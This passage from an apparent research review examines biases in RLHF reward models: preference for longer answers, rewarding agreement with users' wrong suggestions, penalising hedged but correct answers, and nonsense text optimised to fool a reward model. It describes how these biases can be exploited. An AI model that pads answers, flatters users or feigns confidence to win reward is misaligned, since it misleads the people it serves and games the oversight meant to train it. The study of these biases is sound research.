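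Newer reward models still have stranger preferences. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open model, often favours answers with redundant spacing or made-up content, which few people would knowingly choose.

Recent evidence about people is mixed on length. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* analyses about 49,000 votes by people in Britain and the United States who had talked to two anonymous chatbots. It uses language models to score the conversations and adjusts for the strength of each chatbot. A conversation that was one standard deviation wordier than its rival won about 49 percent of the time, and one that was more flattering by the same amount won about 53 percent. Before the adjustment, the flattery figure was 57 percent, partly because of other differences between the chatbots. Prolific warns that an ordinary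 reward model would learn this inflated preference because it does not have information about which chatbot wrote an answer. This spurious correlation, added to people's small real preference for flattery, could make a reward model favour flattery more than people do without any peak shift.

Older data show a clear preference for length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed about 29,000 ratings that people gave to chatbot answers in 2023. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. But the median answer had only 57 words, and today's chatbots often write far more. The two studies used different methods, so the contrast may not be a real change. If it is, the simplest explanation is that people prefer longer answers only up to a certain length. A reward model trained mostly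 on short answers could then learn people's preference correctly for those answers and still overrate long ones by extending the trend.

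## How scores change with length and stated confidence

To look for a peak, researchers need scores at many lengths or many degrees of confidence, and few have collected them.

### A curve that flattens

The most detailed curve comes from *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, a 2025 preprint revised in 2026. Kangwen Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on 30,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF and tested them on about 5,000 others. People had chosen the longer answer in 58 percent of the test pairs. In the preprint, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, agreed with people's choice in 80.05 percent of those pairs, but in only 58.72 percent of the pairs where people had chosen the shorter answer. The revised figures are 80.72 and 56.88 percent for the same base model, and 80.86 and 47.63 percent for a reward model built on Gemma2-9B.

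The preprint's figures imply that the reward model picked the longer answer in about 64 percent of the pairs with unequal lengths, while people picked it in 59 percent. Some of that gap is expected, because a model that always picks the answer more likely to win exaggerates any preference in the labels.

To see how the score changes with length, the team trained a second, much smaller network to predict the reward model's score from the number of tokens alone. In the preprint, the predicted score rises in a nearly straight line below 100 tokens and more slowly, with some fluctuation, from 100 to 200. Beyond 200 tokens, the team could not distinguish the relationship from noise. In the revised version, the predicted score again follows a nearly straight line below 100 tokens, then becomes much flatter and in some cases declines slightly.

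A correction based on the fitted curve also worked better than one that assumed a straight line. When the uncorrected Qwen reward model picked the best of eight answers, the winners averaged 148 tokens, and GPT-4 preferred them to the original chatbot's answers 68 percent of the time after an adjustment for length. A penalty proportional to length barely changed these figures (144 tokens and 69 percent), while the curve-based correction reduced the average to 125 tokens and raised the preference rate to 73 percent. The curve-based method also retrained the reward model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the curve's shape.

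The flattening is evidence against unlimited growth in scores. If a reward model added the same number of points for every word, its scores would not flatten. Even a network that extrapolates in a straight line past its data would start from a slope near zero. Lamparth and colleagues consider the flattening consistent with each extra token carrying less information as answers get longer.

The levelling off in scores is not evidence of a peak. The test answers came from the same collection as the training answers, so the curve describes scores within the training range, and the plots stop at about 300 tokens. People's preference for length may level off at the same point, in which case the reward model has simply learned that preference.

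Long answers are also scarce in this collection, so the right-hand end of the curve is unreliable. Suppose scores at any given length have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the average would then be 0.1 points for 400 answers but 0.5 points for 16. A rise or fall of a few tenths of a point among the longest answers would be indistinguishable from chance variation.

The steep early rise could partly reflect completeness, because a 20-token answer may be a refusal or a question to the user, while a 100-token answer is more likely to address the request. The curve also combines answers to different prompts, whose scores aren't directly comparable because training leaves a separate constant undetermined for each prompt.

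### Other models and other prompts

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) plotted score against length for ten reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 answer pairs. They used locally weighted regression, which estimates the curve at each length by fitting a line mainly to answers of similar length, and described the relationship as non-linear. The correlations between length and score ranged from −0.04 to 0.41, and only one was negative. The better answer is the shorter one in 60 percent of RewardBench pairs, so an accurate reward model's scores should correlate slightly negatively with length.

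These curves could easily miss a peak. They end at 2,000 characters, or roughly 350 words. The team's calculations on this benchmark also used a regression that fits each point using 90 percent of the answers. If the plotted curves use the same setting, the smoothing would largely remove a bump over a narrow range of lengths.

Averaging over prompts can also hide a peak. If the score falls by one point between 100 and 300 tokens for quick factual questions but rises by one point for requests for an explanation, the changes cancel and the average curve is flat when there are equal numbers of each. Group averages were misleading in the experiments on people for a similar reason.

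People's preferences for length vary with the prompt. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that the correlation between length and people's ratings differed between online forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They added a component to a reward model that sets the weight of length according to the prompt. This model matched 63.2 percent of human choices in WebGPT, compared with 62.2 percent for an ordinary reward model and 57.9 percent for one designed to exclude length. Some of a reward model's dependence on length therefore helps to predict what people choose.

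Bu and colleagues classify questions as "length-sensitive" or "length-neutral" based on which answer won, not on the question itself. Their ordinary reward model picked the longer answer in about 81 percent of the pairs where people had chosen the longer one, and in 64 percent of the pairs where people had chosen the shorter one. Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of gap. It doesn't show whether the reward model had learned different length preferences for different kinds of question. If it had, peak shift would predict that the model favours explanations that are too long and factual answers that are too short. Looking for reward models that favour overly short answers to factual questions would therefore be informative.

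A cleaner design would vary the length of a single answer in steps. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes such a test, using steps of 256 tokens. The score did not rise steadily with length, but the text was nonsense optimised to fool the reward model. The best controlled test on meaningful answers compares only two lengths.

### Padded answers to arithmetic problems

Length is easier to isolate in arithmetic, because an explanation can get longer without changing the result. Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model attempt each problem in a set of school problems 100 times, and kept one right and one wrong solution per problem. The right solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The Llama model then rewrote each right solution with more explanation and context, raising the average to 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the right solution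 to the wrong one as often after the rewrite as before it.

| Reward model | Concise right solution wins | Verbose right solution wins | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

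The OpenAssistant model dates from 2023 and uses DeBERTa, an older language model. It chose the right solution 84 percent of the time when that solution was verbose but did no better than chance when it was concise, so the 84 percent reflects length rather than correctness. The four newer reward models chose the right solution less often when it was verbose.

On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of prompt, the newer models' scores still correlate positively with length, at 0.27 to 0.47. Among 64 ordinary solutions to the same arithmetic problem, the average correlation is close to zero (between −0.02 and 0.03). Their arithmetic scores thus seem roughly level over ordinary lengths and lower at nearly three times the usual length.

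Of these studies' results, this is the closest to the decline that strict peak shift predicts, but it has simpler explanations. The rewriting may have introduced mistakes or tedious repetition, which a good reward model should penalise. Rewriting each solution twice, as Reber and colleagues did in their work on counterfactual pairs, would help to rule this out. Answers of 477 words are also probably common in the newer models' training data, so the models may not be extrapolating when they give these answers lower scores.

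### When curated data reverse the preference

Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' length penalty to curated training data, which the developers designed to remove the preference for verbosity. If this is right, whether a model favours longer or shorter answers depends on its training pairs. That would count against any account in which neural networks favour longer text whatever they are trained on.

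The reversal alone does little to distinguish between annotator bias, spurious correlation and peak shift, because all three predict a weaker preference for length when more of the rejected answers are long. Knowing the lengths in the curated pairs would help more. None of the three explanations would straightforwardly predict a penalty if chosen and rejected solutions to mathematical problems were equally long on average, but all three would if the rejected ones were longer. In that case, peak shift would also predict that solutions somewhat shorter than the chosen ones score highest. The arithmetic test can't check this, because it has no version shorter than the ordinary solution.

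The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because the OpenAssistant model differs from the newer ones in size, age and design too. A better test would swap the chosen and rejected answers in the same pairs, as Geng and colleagues did when training a chatbot.

### Biases that lie along one direction

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove each bias without retraining the models. They averaged a reward model's final hidden states for verbose solutions, subtracted the average for concise ones, and rescaled the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction p. From each answer's hidden state h they subtracted the part that lies along p:

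$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Removing the component of the hidden state h along the unit vector p lowers the score by (p·h)(w·p), where w holds the weights of the linear head. An answer whose hidden state has no component along p keeps its score.

The correction reduced the newer models' gap between concise and verbose solutions from 8–25 points to 3–6 points. The OpenAssistant model's gap almost vanished, but the model's scores still did not separate right solutions from wrong ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point. The same method removed most of the penalty for hedged answers and part of the models' bias towards options in a particular list position.

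The correction did not work for agreement with the user. In one test, the user suggested an answer to a multiple-choice arithmetic problem. On problems the Allen Institute model would otherwise have got right, its rate of endorsing wrong suggestions rose from 76 to 89 percent after the correction. On problems it would otherwise have got wrong, its rate of endorsing right suggestions fell from 96 to 28 percent.

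Fein and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier to tell verbose from concise solutions by their hidden states. In the four newer models, it gave the verbose solution the higher value in more than 99 percent of comparisons. For a classifier trained to tell agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one, the figure was 49 to 77 percent, where 50 is chance. This suggests that the models represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way, so removing one also removes the other.

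This makes spurious correlation a more natural explanation than peak shift for this kind of flattery. Users are often right, so good answers often agree with them. A reward model that can't separate helpful agreement from harmful agreement will reward both, even when the answers fall within its training range.

The success with length is harder to interpret. The score changes linearly with a verbose solution's position along p, but that position need not change linearly as the text grows. It could rise quickly at first and then level off, as the curve from Zhao and colleagues does. Length and flattery are also less separate than these results suggest. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which a detector trained to catch verbose answers that exploit a reward model also caught flattering ones, and a detector trained to catch flattering answers also caught verbose ones.

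### Hedging and stated confidence

Fein and colleagues tested confidence by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to otherwise identical answers on four sets of questions. On average, the reward models scored the right answer above a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often when the right answer was hedged. The drop was 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the others. The OpenAssistant model favours verbose solutions, so its penalty for hedging is not just a penalty for length.

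A reward model can score a plain wrong answer above a hedged right one. This is a fault, though preferring a plain right answer to a hedged right one may be reasonable. The models also usually scored the plain version higher when both answers were wrong, although the Allen Institute model scored the hedged version higher on one set of questions. The models could have learned this preference from annotators, who in some preference datasets favour answers that don't express uncertainty.

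An earlier experiment, in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), used numbers instead of phrases. It added a line to answers from RewardBench stating confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. One copy of each answer had a random number from 7 to 10, and the other had one from 0 to 3. ArmoRM consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had the low number and the worse answer had the high one, ArmoRM chose the worse answer much more often than before.

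Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no such confidence ratings, so annotators can't have taught the preference directly by choosing answers with higher numbers. It may have carried over from a preference for assured language, or from text in which a high number means a good rating. Peak shift could contribute only if the model treats a higher number as more of the same quality that distinguished chosen from rejected answers, which the experiment did not test.

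The experiment also can't show whether the score has a peak, because it compares only two bands of stated confidence on a scale that stops at 10. For example, a learner might score answers by similarity, with a gradient 3 points wide, after training on chosen answers with a confidence of 8 and rejected ones with a confidence of 5. Up to a constant factor, its scores would be 0.39 at 8, 0.53 at 9 and 0.55 at 10, then fall to 0.47 at 11 if the scale continued. Within the scale, this learner is hard to tell from one whose scores keep rising with confidence.

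Researchers could avoid the problem by keeping the confidence stated in training answers well below the top of the scale. If all the training answers stated a confidence between 2 and 5, scores would have room to peak beyond that range, between 6 and 10. Researchers could instead count assurances, such as "certainly" or "without doubt", because that count has no upper limit.

Fein and colleagues later used the words "low", "medium" and "high", because some reward models favour particular numbers. For each answer, they recorded which word earned the highest score, and tested whether higher confidence went with correct answers. The correlation was 0.00 for the OpenAssistant model and between 0.07 and 0.35 for the newer ones. The newer models' preference for confidence therefore depends at least slightly on correctness. Testing three levels could reveal a peak at "medium", but the correlation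 doesn't show how the three scores compare.

### What the base model contributes

Three of the reward models in Fein and colleagues' study went through the same Skywork training process but started from different language models, and their biases differed in size.

| Base model | Drop for verbose solutions (points) | Drop for hedged answers (points) | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Correlation of score with length |
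|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 7.5 | 27.1 | 31% | 0.27 |
| Qwen 8B | 13.9 | 23.1 | 24% | 0.30 |
| Qwen 0.6B | 11.8 | 30.6 | 43% | 0.47 |

Bu and colleagues found larger differences when they trained ordinary reward models on WebGPT. The correlation between length and score was 0.51 with Vicuna-7B as the base, 0.44 with Llama-3-8B and 0.27 with Vicuna-13B. All three reward models learned from the same preference pairs, so the pairs alone can't explain the differences.

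A reward model's preferences may survive from pretraining, when the language model it is built on learns from a very large body of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama and Gemma. Early in preference training, the Llama-based model favoured words about individual agency, such as "decision" and "accuracy", while the Gemma-based one favoured words about community, such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". This difference shrank as training continued. But in another pair of reward models, trained with a method that preserves more of the base model, a clear gap remained after more than 630,000 preferences. These results concern values, so they show only that a preference for length could persist in the same way.

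A second possibility is that base models differ in how well they detect quality, and the weaker ones rely more on length. The smallest Skywork model had the highest correlation between score and length, which fits this account. The WebGPT results fit it less well. The reward model built on Llama-3-8B matched human choices most often (64.5 percent) but depended on length much more than the one built on Vicuna-13B, which matched 63.3 percent.

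Peak shift should also vary with the base model, because the base largely determines which answers the reward model treats as similar, and so how wide its gradients are. A difference between base models would support peak shift only if the peak moved further from the chosen answers in models with wider gradients.
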